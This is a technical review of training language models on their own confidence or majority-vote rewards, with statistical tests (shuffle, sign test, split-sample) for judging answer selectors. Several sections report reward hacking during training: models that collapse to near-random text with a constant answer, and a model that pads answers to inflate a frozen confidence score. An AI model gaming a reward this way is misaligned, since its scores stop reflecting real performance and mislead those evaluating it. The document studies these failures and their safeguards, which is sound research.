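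For example, suppose two of ten responses give the same wrong answer, one is right, and the other seven are wrong in different ways. The vote picks the repeated wrong answer, but seven of the ten rewards are still correct. However, the three incorrect rewards favor the majority's error and penalize the right answer, so the update still moves the model in the wrong direction on this question. The correct zeros mainly reduce the probability of other errors. This high share of correct rewards also depends on errors being scattered, and the wrong answers of reasoning models tend to cluster.

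Some of the benefit may not depend on the labels being correct. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on small datasets avoided collapse, and could still improve reasoning, even when every initial majority answer was wrong. A wrong label can still reward a response for being complete, readable and consistent with other responses, which may help on other questions.

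### What the sharpening theory assumes

Training a model on its own judgments can't add information it doesn't already contain. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how it might still help. A model can easily compute the probability of a given response, but finding its most likely response can be computationally intractable. Training could move probability toward responses the model already rates highly but rarely writes, which they call sharpening.

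Their main theory uses the log-probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, under the original model, as the reward. Training maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from that model. The best solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)/\beta}=\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely response.

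Huang and colleagues prove that two kinds of training can approach this result. The first samples many responses, keeps the most probable one and trains the model to imitate it. This works if the original model assigns enough probability to the responses it should learn, and no method of the same kind needs substantially fewer samples in the worst case. The second uses reinforcement learning and, with deliberate exploration, can succeed even when the original model rarely produces those responses.

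The proofs are about reaching the most certain responses. Huang and colleagues assume that these responses are also better, and they support this assumption with experiments in which choosing the most probable of 50 responses often beat greedy decoding, though not for every model and task.

The most probable response may also disagree with the majority answer. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through six solutions with probability 0.1 each, and a wrong answer through one solution with probability 0.4. A majority vote over many samples returns the right answer. Sharpening with $\beta=1$ squares each solution's probability before rescaling, which lowers the right answer's total from 0.60 to 0.27.

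He and colleagues extend the idea to other rewards, including majority votes and entropy. They find that all these rewards push the model toward its initial preferences, so training helps when confidence and correctness agree at the start and does damage when they don't. Huang and colleagues' theory keeps the scorer fixed, while TTRL and Intuitor recompute the reward using the model as it trains.

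### When accuracy peaks and what follows

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for much longer, rewarding it for agreeing with its own majority answer. On two of their three training sets, it did about as well at its peak as the same model trained on correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, its accuracy on other competitions peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving.

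When the model collapsed, the reward suddenly rose while accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This maximizes the reward, because a model that always answers "1" gives perfectly consistent answers. Training on the easier MATH problems led to a similar collapse after more than two passes through the data.

Confidence rewards peaked sooner. Zhang and colleagues trained several Qwen models on MATH with self-certainty, negative entropy or average log-probability as the reward. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, in some cases to below its starting point. Their breakdown of Qwen2.5-3B's answers to MATH-500 shows where the early gain came from:

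| Updates | Right, in the required format | Right, in any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

The model learned to present its answers properly but never solved more problems. (The paper gives the last total as 235, but its breakdown adds up to 261 right answers and 235 wrong ones.) Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in reasoning, also became rarer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training first stops the model from hesitating too much and then makes it commit too early.

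The size of the gain depends heavily on the starting model. Base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, gained the most, while instruction-tuned models gained little. Zhang and colleagues blended the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in varying proportions. Blends with an initial entropy of 0.489 or more improved clearly, and those at 0.436 or less barely improved. Qwen2.5-Math, which had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, kept improving throughout. A model's prior knowledge can also be too weak, since Intuitor failed to raise a base Llama-3.2-3B from near-zero accuracy. Instruction tuning doesn't rule out a gain, though, because Intuitor improved the instruction-tuned version of that model from 43.6% to 47.6% on MATH.

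Training on code produces the same rise and fall. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 6,753 programming problems. Its LiveCodeBench score peaked at 16.6% after 30 updates with the entropy reward and at 15.1% after 50 with average log-probability. With self-certainty, the score fell to 9.3% by update 200. With rewards from real test cases, it reached 15.4% at update 100 without collapsing. By then, all the confidence rewards had shortened the average response from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while the model trained with test cases still wrote about 5,300.

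The studies used different numbers of questions per update. Counted in questions, performance peaked after roughly 1,900 to 3,200 with the confidence rewards and after 6,400 to 9,600 with the majority reward on DAPO, which is less than one pass through the data. The models and tasks also differed, so these figures don't prove that a majority reward keeps improving a model for longer.

Not every run collapses. Intuitor was stable for two passes through MATH with Qwen2.5-3B, a model that declined in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Training settings may explain the difference, because Intuitor made Qwen2.5-7B worse at one learning rate but worked at one-third of that rate. However, in a study by He and colleagues, performance rose and then fell across methods even after tuning. They attribute the timing mainly to what the model had learned before this training.

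Long training may also make the signal less useful for choosing among samples later. Jin and colleagues found that after 105 updates on self-certainty, the score had risen for both right and wrong programs and separated them less well than it did in the model trained on test cases. In a shorter run on mathematics, however, Zhao and colleagues found that Intuitor improved the separation. Both comparisons mix answers to different questions, so neither measures how well the score selects among answers to the same question.

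### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems, with their correct answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. At that point, accuracy on the other test sets was also close to its best. This method requires some labels, but far fewer than training on them would.

Training with a majority reward can stop by itself when the set of questions is small. Once all the responses to a question agree, every advantage is zero and that question no longer changes the model. With the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon reached this state and its accuracy held steady. With a larger set, the samples still disagree on some questions, so the model keeps changing. Confidence rewards have no such stopping point, because one response is nearly always slightly more certain than another, and GRPO magnifies small differences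 when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This may be why training on only 279 LiveCodeBench problems slowed the decline in Jin and colleagues' tests but didn't prevent it.

Freezing the source of the reward stabilized training with majority votes but not with self-certainty. Shafayat and colleagues took majority answers from the original model once and used them as labels throughout. Training became stable and reached similar accuracy, because answering "1" to everything no longer earned a reward. But the original vote's mistakes remained in the labels. When Zhao and colleagues froze the model that computed self-certainty, accuracy collapsed near update 100. The model being trained had learned to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer. This worked because a frozen confidence score can reward any text that looks certain, whereas with a frozen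 label only one answer to each question earns a reward.

Other safeguards change the questions or limit how far the model can move:

- **Easier questions:** Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO on which the original samples agreed most. This required no labels, and accuracy held up over three passes through the data.
- **A penalty for drifting from the original model:** With Intuitor, a moderate penalty made little difference in mathematics but raised LiveCodeBench accuracy from 8.1% to 15.3%.
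- **A bonus for rare answers:** Hwang and Hwang calculate that the bonus needs a weight above $1/\log(G-1)$, or about 0.29 for groups of 32. It needs to be two to three times larger if the system adds it after GRPO's division. On MATH-500, a bonus added before the division prevented collapse and raised the 32-sample ceiling, but lowered the accuracy of a single sample compared with plain TTRL.

The bonus is useful mainly if a good selector will choose among the samples afterward, because the extra right answers come mixed with more wrong ones.

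None of these measures identifies which majority answers are wrong. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tries to make the labels less dependent on one view of the question, by using a second version of the data or by separating the reward from the current model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an outside tool, which can reject a common wrong answer before training rewards it. On tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one, He and colleagues rewarded answers that passed a check and found steady improvement without collapse.

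Training can also use verified answers, but how best to combine them with confidence is unsettled. When Zhao and colleagues gave equal weight to Intuitor and to correct answers, accuracy on MATH-500 was 63.2%, slightly below the 63.6% from correct answers alone. One pass with Intuitor followed by one with correct answers reached 67.2%, compared with 64.4% for two passes with correct answers. Jin and colleagues saw no such advantage for code. Starting from a model with 50 updates on self-certainty, 40 updates with real test cases reached 15.1%, about the same as training with test cases from the beginning. Starting after 105 updates, they reached only 12.0%. A late start did less harm with the entropy reward, still reaching 14.8%.

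## Which tests separate a useful selector from one that repeats the model's errors?

It is safer to test a confidence signal before training a model on it. Three tests cover most of what a developer needs to know. A shuffle test compares the selector with a random pick, a count of rescues and regressions compares it with the majority vote, and a split-sample test shows whether it favors the model's common errors. All three need questions with known answers and several samples per question.

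### What to record first

The developer should store each sample's final answer and score, not just whether the answer was right. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) explains that a vote's accuracy depends on how the wrong samples are spread across different wrong answers. The rule that decides which answers match must not use the answer key.

Ties also need a fixed rule. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* counts every tied vote as wrong, which makes the majority vote easier to beat. Breaking ties at random would pick the right answer in about half of the two-way ties between a right and a wrong answer.

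Training and tuning should use different questions from the test, and related questions must stay on the same side of the split. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) used a benchmark whose easier and harder versions came from the same 100 original questions. One of the paper's methods looked better when the versions were split separately at each difficulty level than when they were split by original question. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin reports a similar mistake in earlier work, where a random split put examples built from the same item into both the training and test data and inflated the probe's results.

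### Shuffling scores within each question

The shuffle test has four steps:

1. Keep only the mixed questions and calculate the selector's accuracy on them. If several samples tie for the top score, count the fraction of them that are correct.
2. Within each question, shuffle the scores among the samples at random and leave the answers where they are.
3. Recalculate the accuracy.
4. Repeat the shuffle $B$ times, for example 9,999, and count the number of shuffles $b$ that do at least as well as the real scores.

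The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+b}{B+1}.$$

Adding one counts the real arrangement among the possible ones, so the p-value can never be zero. *UtilityBench* (2026) used this formula to test whether people and language models agree on how serious different errors are. None of its 9,999 shuffles within groups matched the real correlation, so the p-value was 0.0001.

A signal can't pass this test by recognizing easy questions, because scores are shuffled only among samples of the same question. If all samples of a question get the same score, shuffling changes nothing, and the real result is exactly at chance.

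Unmixed questions add the same amount to the score in every shuffle, so including them wouldn't change the p-value. But it would make the gain look smaller and hide how little data the test has. If half the samples are correct on each of four mixed questions, picking at random gets all four right one time in 16, so even a perfect score on those questions would be weak evidence.

When the selector simply returns the top-scoring sample, each shuffle is a random pick, so the p-value can be calculated exactly. It was 0.000024 for Kirin's probe on the first pool of logic puzzles. But surface features did as well as that probe, so passing this test doesn't show that a signal contains information unavailable to an outside observer.

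Shuffling the scores in a weighted vote leaves the number of votes for each answer unchanged, so it measures how well the vote does with meaningless weights. That is usually much better than a random pick. A weighted vote can therefore easily beat a random pick but do no better than the shuffled version, because all of its accuracy came from the vote counts.

A simple shuffle test is too lenient if the developer has tuned the selector on the test questions. Suppose a developer tries probes on 20 layers, none of which contains useful information, and reports the best. If the layers' results were independent, at least one would have a p-value below 0.05 about 64% of the time. To avoid this, the developer can choose the layer on separate questions, or repeat the whole search for every shuffle, as *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) did with its classifier's settings.

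A single run with shuffled labels can't replace the full test, because it doesn't show how much the results vary. Kirin trained one probe with shuffled labels at each of several points in the model. These probes scored between 0.33 and 0.42, above the chance level of 0.28, and Kirin couldn't find out why.

A p-value doesn't measure the size of the gain, so the developer also needs a confidence interval for it. The interval should come from resampling whole problems with replacement, keeping each problem's samples together. With 64 samples for each of 30 problems, resampling the 1,920 samples individually would treat them as independent, when most of the uncertainty comes from having only 30 problems. *PerfArena* (2026), a benchmark of how fast model-written code runs, also resamples whole problems, because solutions to one problem in different programming languages are correlated.

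### Counting changes from the vote

To compare a selector with the vote, the developer runs both on the same samples and looks only at the questions where they differ. With $R$ rescues and $D$ regressions on $N$ questions, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta=\frac{R-D}{N}.$$

For example, 7 rescues and 3 regressions on 200 questions raise accuracy by two percentage points. To see whether this could be luck, suppose the selector is no better than the vote, so that each change is equally likely to be a rescue or a regression. The chance of at least seven rescues in ten changes is then

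$$\frac{120+45+10+1}{1024}\approx 0.17.$$

Doubling this probability to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.34. This is the two-sided sign test, or exact McNemar test. Two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about a third of the time.

The same two-point gain is more convincing when it is measured on more questions. On 600 questions, 21 rescues and 9 regressions give a p-value of 0.043. Even with no regressions, it takes at least six rescues to get a p-value below 0.05.

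*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* had enough data to detect a gain of this size. It divides 128 samples per question into 16 groups and moves part of the vote from groups whose samples disagree to groups with similar reasoning. On 8,099 questions, this produced 366 rescues and 185 regressions, a gain of 2.24 points. The gain is very unlikely to be luck, although some of the rescues may come from counting ties against the plain vote. A more cautious version had 187 rescues and 39 regressions. On questions where either this version or the plain vote was right, but not both, this version was right 83% of the time, compared with 66% for the first version. Its net gain was smaller because it changed fewer answers.

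A signal's overall accuracy poorly predicts its accuracy on these changes, because they come mostly from close votes. Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, took seven samples from GPT-4o mini and replaced one of the seven votes with another call's. The replacement could change the outcome only if one vote had decided it. Another call to GPT-4o mini was right 65.4% of the time overall but 44.1% of the time in these close cases, and using it did not improve accuracy. Much of that drop is expected, because a case counted as close only if three or four of the seven samples were correct. A call to the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right about 86% of the time both overall and in the close cases, and it raised accuracy in the close cases by 24.2 points.

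When Shu reversed the two models' roles, the replacement lowered accuracy in close cases by 11.2 points. But each vote in these experiments recorded only whether a sample was right, which requires the answer key. With an ordinary vote over answers, the loss shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer significant.

### How much evidence it takes to overrule a vote

The vote is itself evidence, so a signal has to be strong enough to outweigh it. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, turn this into a condition that a developer can check in advance. Suppose a checker judges each solution sound or flawed. The strength of a "sound" verdict is the likelihood ratio

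$$\Lambda=\frac{\Pr(\text{judged sound}\mid\text{correct})}{\Pr(\text{judged sound}\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

Let $p(v)$ be the probability that an answer with $v$ votes is correct. Choosing an answer with $v_c$ votes over one with $v_m$ makes sense only if

$$\Lambda>\frac{p(v_m)/[1-p(v_m)]}{p(v_c)/[1-p(v_c)]}.$$

On the development questions from GSM8K, with four samples each, answers with three votes were right 77.8% of the time and answers with one vote 9.7% of the time. Overruling a 3–1 vote therefore needed a ratio above about 32, while breaking a tie needed one above only 1.

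Small models with 4 to 12 billion parameters generated the sampled solutions. In one condition each model checked its own solutions, and in the other GPT-OSS-120B checked them. Neither checker was shown the vote counts. The table includes the mathematics questions from JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions.

| Benchmark | Checker | Rescues | Regressions | Change in accuracy | Likelihood ratio |
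|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Same model | 18 | 57 | −3.3 points | 1.6 |
| GSM8K | GPT-OSS-120B | 61 | 2 | +5.0 points | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | Same model | 28 | 50 | −2.3 points | 1.3 |
| MATH-500 | GPT-OSS-120B | 59 | 1 | +5.9 points | 11.8 |
| JEEBench | Same model | 33 | 50 | −2.2 points | not stated |
| JEEBench | GPT-OSS-120B | 28 | 1 | +3.5 points | 48.9 |

The models' verdicts on their own work were too weak to justify overruling any vote that wasn't tied, so acting on them did more harm than good. The loss on JEEBench could be due to chance ($p=0.078$). Half of the questions were altered versions that GPT-OSS-120B had helped approve, which may have favored it as a checker. On the unaltered originals, using it as the checker still gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points.

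Agrawal and colleagues didn't measure how accurately GPT-OSS-120B answers the original questions on its own. If it is more accurate that way, there is little reason to have it check a weaker model's answers.

### Testing for entrenchment with split samples

A selector can beat a random pick overall and still favor the model's errors on questions where the most common answer is wrong. Testing this takes two separate sets of samples, one to find those questions and another to score the selector:

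1. Split each question's samples into two halves at random.
2. Use the first half to find the questions where the majority answer is wrong.
3. In the second half, keep those questions if they are mixed, and calculate the measure of entrenchment on them: the average of the selector's result minus the fraction of correct samples.
4. Swap the halves, average the two results, and repeat with many random splits.

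To get a p-value, the developer shuffles the scores within each half, repeats the calculation, and counts how often the average is at least as low as it was with the real scores. A score that depends on other samples, such as agreement, must use only samples from the half the selector is choosing from.

Using the same samples to find questions with a wrong majority and to test a selector would make any selector that follows agreement appear to repeat the model's errors. For example, suppose a model answers two questions, each with two possible answers. On the first, it gives the right and wrong answers equally often, so there is no consistent error for a selector to repeat. On the second, it gives the wrong answer 70% of the time. The table shows how often a plain vote and a random pick are correct after a first set of nine samples has a wrong majority.

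| Question | Vote, same samples | Random pick, same samples | Vote, nine new samples | Random pick, nine new samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 0% | 36% | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong answer 70% likely | 0% | 27% | 10% | 30% |

Both questions were chosen because the vote was wrong on the original samples, so it looks equally bad on both, even though the wrong majority on the first was just bad luck. On new samples, the vote no longer looks bad on the first question but still chooses the wrong answer too often on the second.

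The same bias affects other measurements. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) looked for the tenth of questions on which irrelevant text lowered a model's accuracy most. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the average drop was 20.6 points when the same responses were used to pick the questions and measure the drop, but 12.0 points when half the responses were used to pick the questions and the other half to measure the drop. They swapped the halves and averaged over 200 random splits, because one split can give an unusual result. In *Forty Questions* (2026), which selects questions that help identify a model, the first ten questions selected using each half of the data had only four in common.

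Below-chance accuracy on these questions indicates entrenchment. A plain vote will usually fall below chance here too, as in the second question above, so the developer should run the same calculation on questions where the first half has a correct majority. A score that is above chance there but below chance where the majority is wrong mostly repeats the vote. If it stays above chance in both groups, it can find correct minority answers.

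Reversing an entrenched score doesn't solve the problem, because in practice nobody knows which questions have a wrong majority. In one engineering question from *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, the groups of samples behind a wrong answer agreed more with each other than those behind the right one. Trusting the groups that agreed less would have selected the right answer, but the same rule did worse over the whole benchmark. None of the features tried reliably identified the questions where it would help.

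The test needs many questions because few of them let a selector improve on the vote. In Li and Long's results, only 33 of the 500 MATH-500 problems had a correct answer that was sampled but lost the vote. Questions with unanimous errors don't help, because a selector has no other answer to choose. Ding found several GPQA questions on which every participant's samples all gave the same wrong answer.

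### Overriding the vote on competition problems

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) counted rescues and regressions for several ways of changing a vote. They used 150 questions from five mathematics competitions and three open reasoning models: an 8-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. Each model's baseline was a vote over 16 responses.

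On average, the vote was right 78.4% of the time and at least one response was right 87.7% of the time, so a perfect selector would have gained only 9.3 points over the vote. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the responses in only 43% of cases (95% interval 32% to 56%).

Changing more votes than that requires new answers. Ma and Zhang collected eight more attempts per question from each of three sources: further reasoning by the same model, programs the model wrote and a computer ran, and reasoning by one of the other two models. They replaced the original answer only if enough of the new attempts agreed on a different one, and they tried minimums of five, six, seven and eight.

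Further reasoning by the same model rarely changed the answer chosen by the original vote. When at least five of the eight new responses had to agree on a replacement, it replaced 1% of all votes and raised accuracy by 0.74 points. When seven or eight had to agree, it replaced none. When the original vote was wrong, at least five new responses repeated the wrong answer 31% of the time, and no answer appeared five times in 60% of cases. The new responses replaced only 4.5% of the wrong votes, and not always with the correct answer.

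Executed programs did better. Requiring five matching results produced 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases, and requiring six produced 2.59 rescues and no regressions. In cases where the vote was wrong, five or more programs repeated the wrong answer only 11% of the time. This suggests that writing a program leads the model away from some of its usual mistakes, but the main experiment can't separate the effect of running the code from that of approaching the problem differently. A smaller test with GPT-OSS-20B compared running the same programs with having the model predict their output. The predictions changed no votes. Running the programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, but the changes came from only five questions.

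A stricter agreement rule can make a method look safer simply because it makes fewer changes. When all eight programs had to agree, the method caused no regressions, but it changed answers on only eight questions. Even if 31% of such changes were regressions, there would be none in eight questions about 5% of the time.

Ma and Zhang found that help from another model raised accuracy when that model was stronger, but they didn't establish an advantage over using the stronger model alone. Adding Qwen3-30B to the distilled DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy by 14.0 points at the loosest setting, yet the combination scored 0.44 points below a vote over the same eight Qwen responses. The best result, from adding Qwen3-30B to GPT-OSS-20B, was 2.00 points above Qwen's eight-response vote, with an interval from −0.44 to 4.67. The intervals weren't adjusted for the number of comparisons, so the evidence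 for a gain is even weaker than that interval suggests.

### Controls and conclusions

A selector that passes all three tests may still owe its gain to something simpler. To check, the developer can run two rival selectors on the same samples, one using only length and other surface features, and the other using another model's scores. Counting rescues and regressions between the new selector and each rival shows whether the model's own signal adds anything. If the other model is stronger, the developer can also use its answers as a baseline.

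Testing a selector on a new benchmark shows whether its gain carries over to another task, provided the developer fixes every setting beforehand, including whether high or low scores count as good. It also helps to define success in advance. Before scoring their held-out GSM8K questions, Agrawal and colleagues required their method to beat the vote by at least three points and to beat universal self-consistency. Their method scored 94.1%, compared with 88.8% for the vote and 89.7% for universal self-consistency.

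Testing many signals, models or benchmarks, as in Althoubi's 280 comparisons, calls for a multiple-testing correction. *PerfArena* uses Holm's method, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. With p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first result is significant, because 0.03 is above the second limit of 0.025 and the method stops there.

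| Result | What it supports | Control needed |
|---|---|---|
| High AUROC over all answers, but no better than shuffled scores | The score may help decide which questions to trust, but there is no evidence that it can select | Enough mixed questions to detect a useful gain |
| Better than shuffled scores, but no better than the vote | The score has some information, but is useful mainly where answers can't be matched | A well-tuned vote on the same samples, with a fair tie rule |
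| More rescues than regressions, but a high p-value | The gain is unproven | More questions, not more samples of the same ones |
| Significantly more rescues than regressions | The selector improves on the vote for this model and benchmark | Length, another model, an unseen benchmark and correction for many comparisons |
| Better than the vote, but no better than length or surface features | The simpler selector is enough | The same comparison after removing unfinished answers |
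| Better than the vote, but no better than a stronger model alone | Using the stronger model directly is the better choice | Equal compute for both |
| Above chance when the majority is right, below chance when it is wrong | The score mostly repeats the model's preferences | Separate samples for finding and scoring the questions |
| Below chance over all mixed questions | The selector entrenches the model's errors | A fresh set of labeled questions before trying the reversed score |
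| A gain on the tuning benchmark that disappears on a new one | The gain depends on the task or on tuning | Labeled examples of the intended task |
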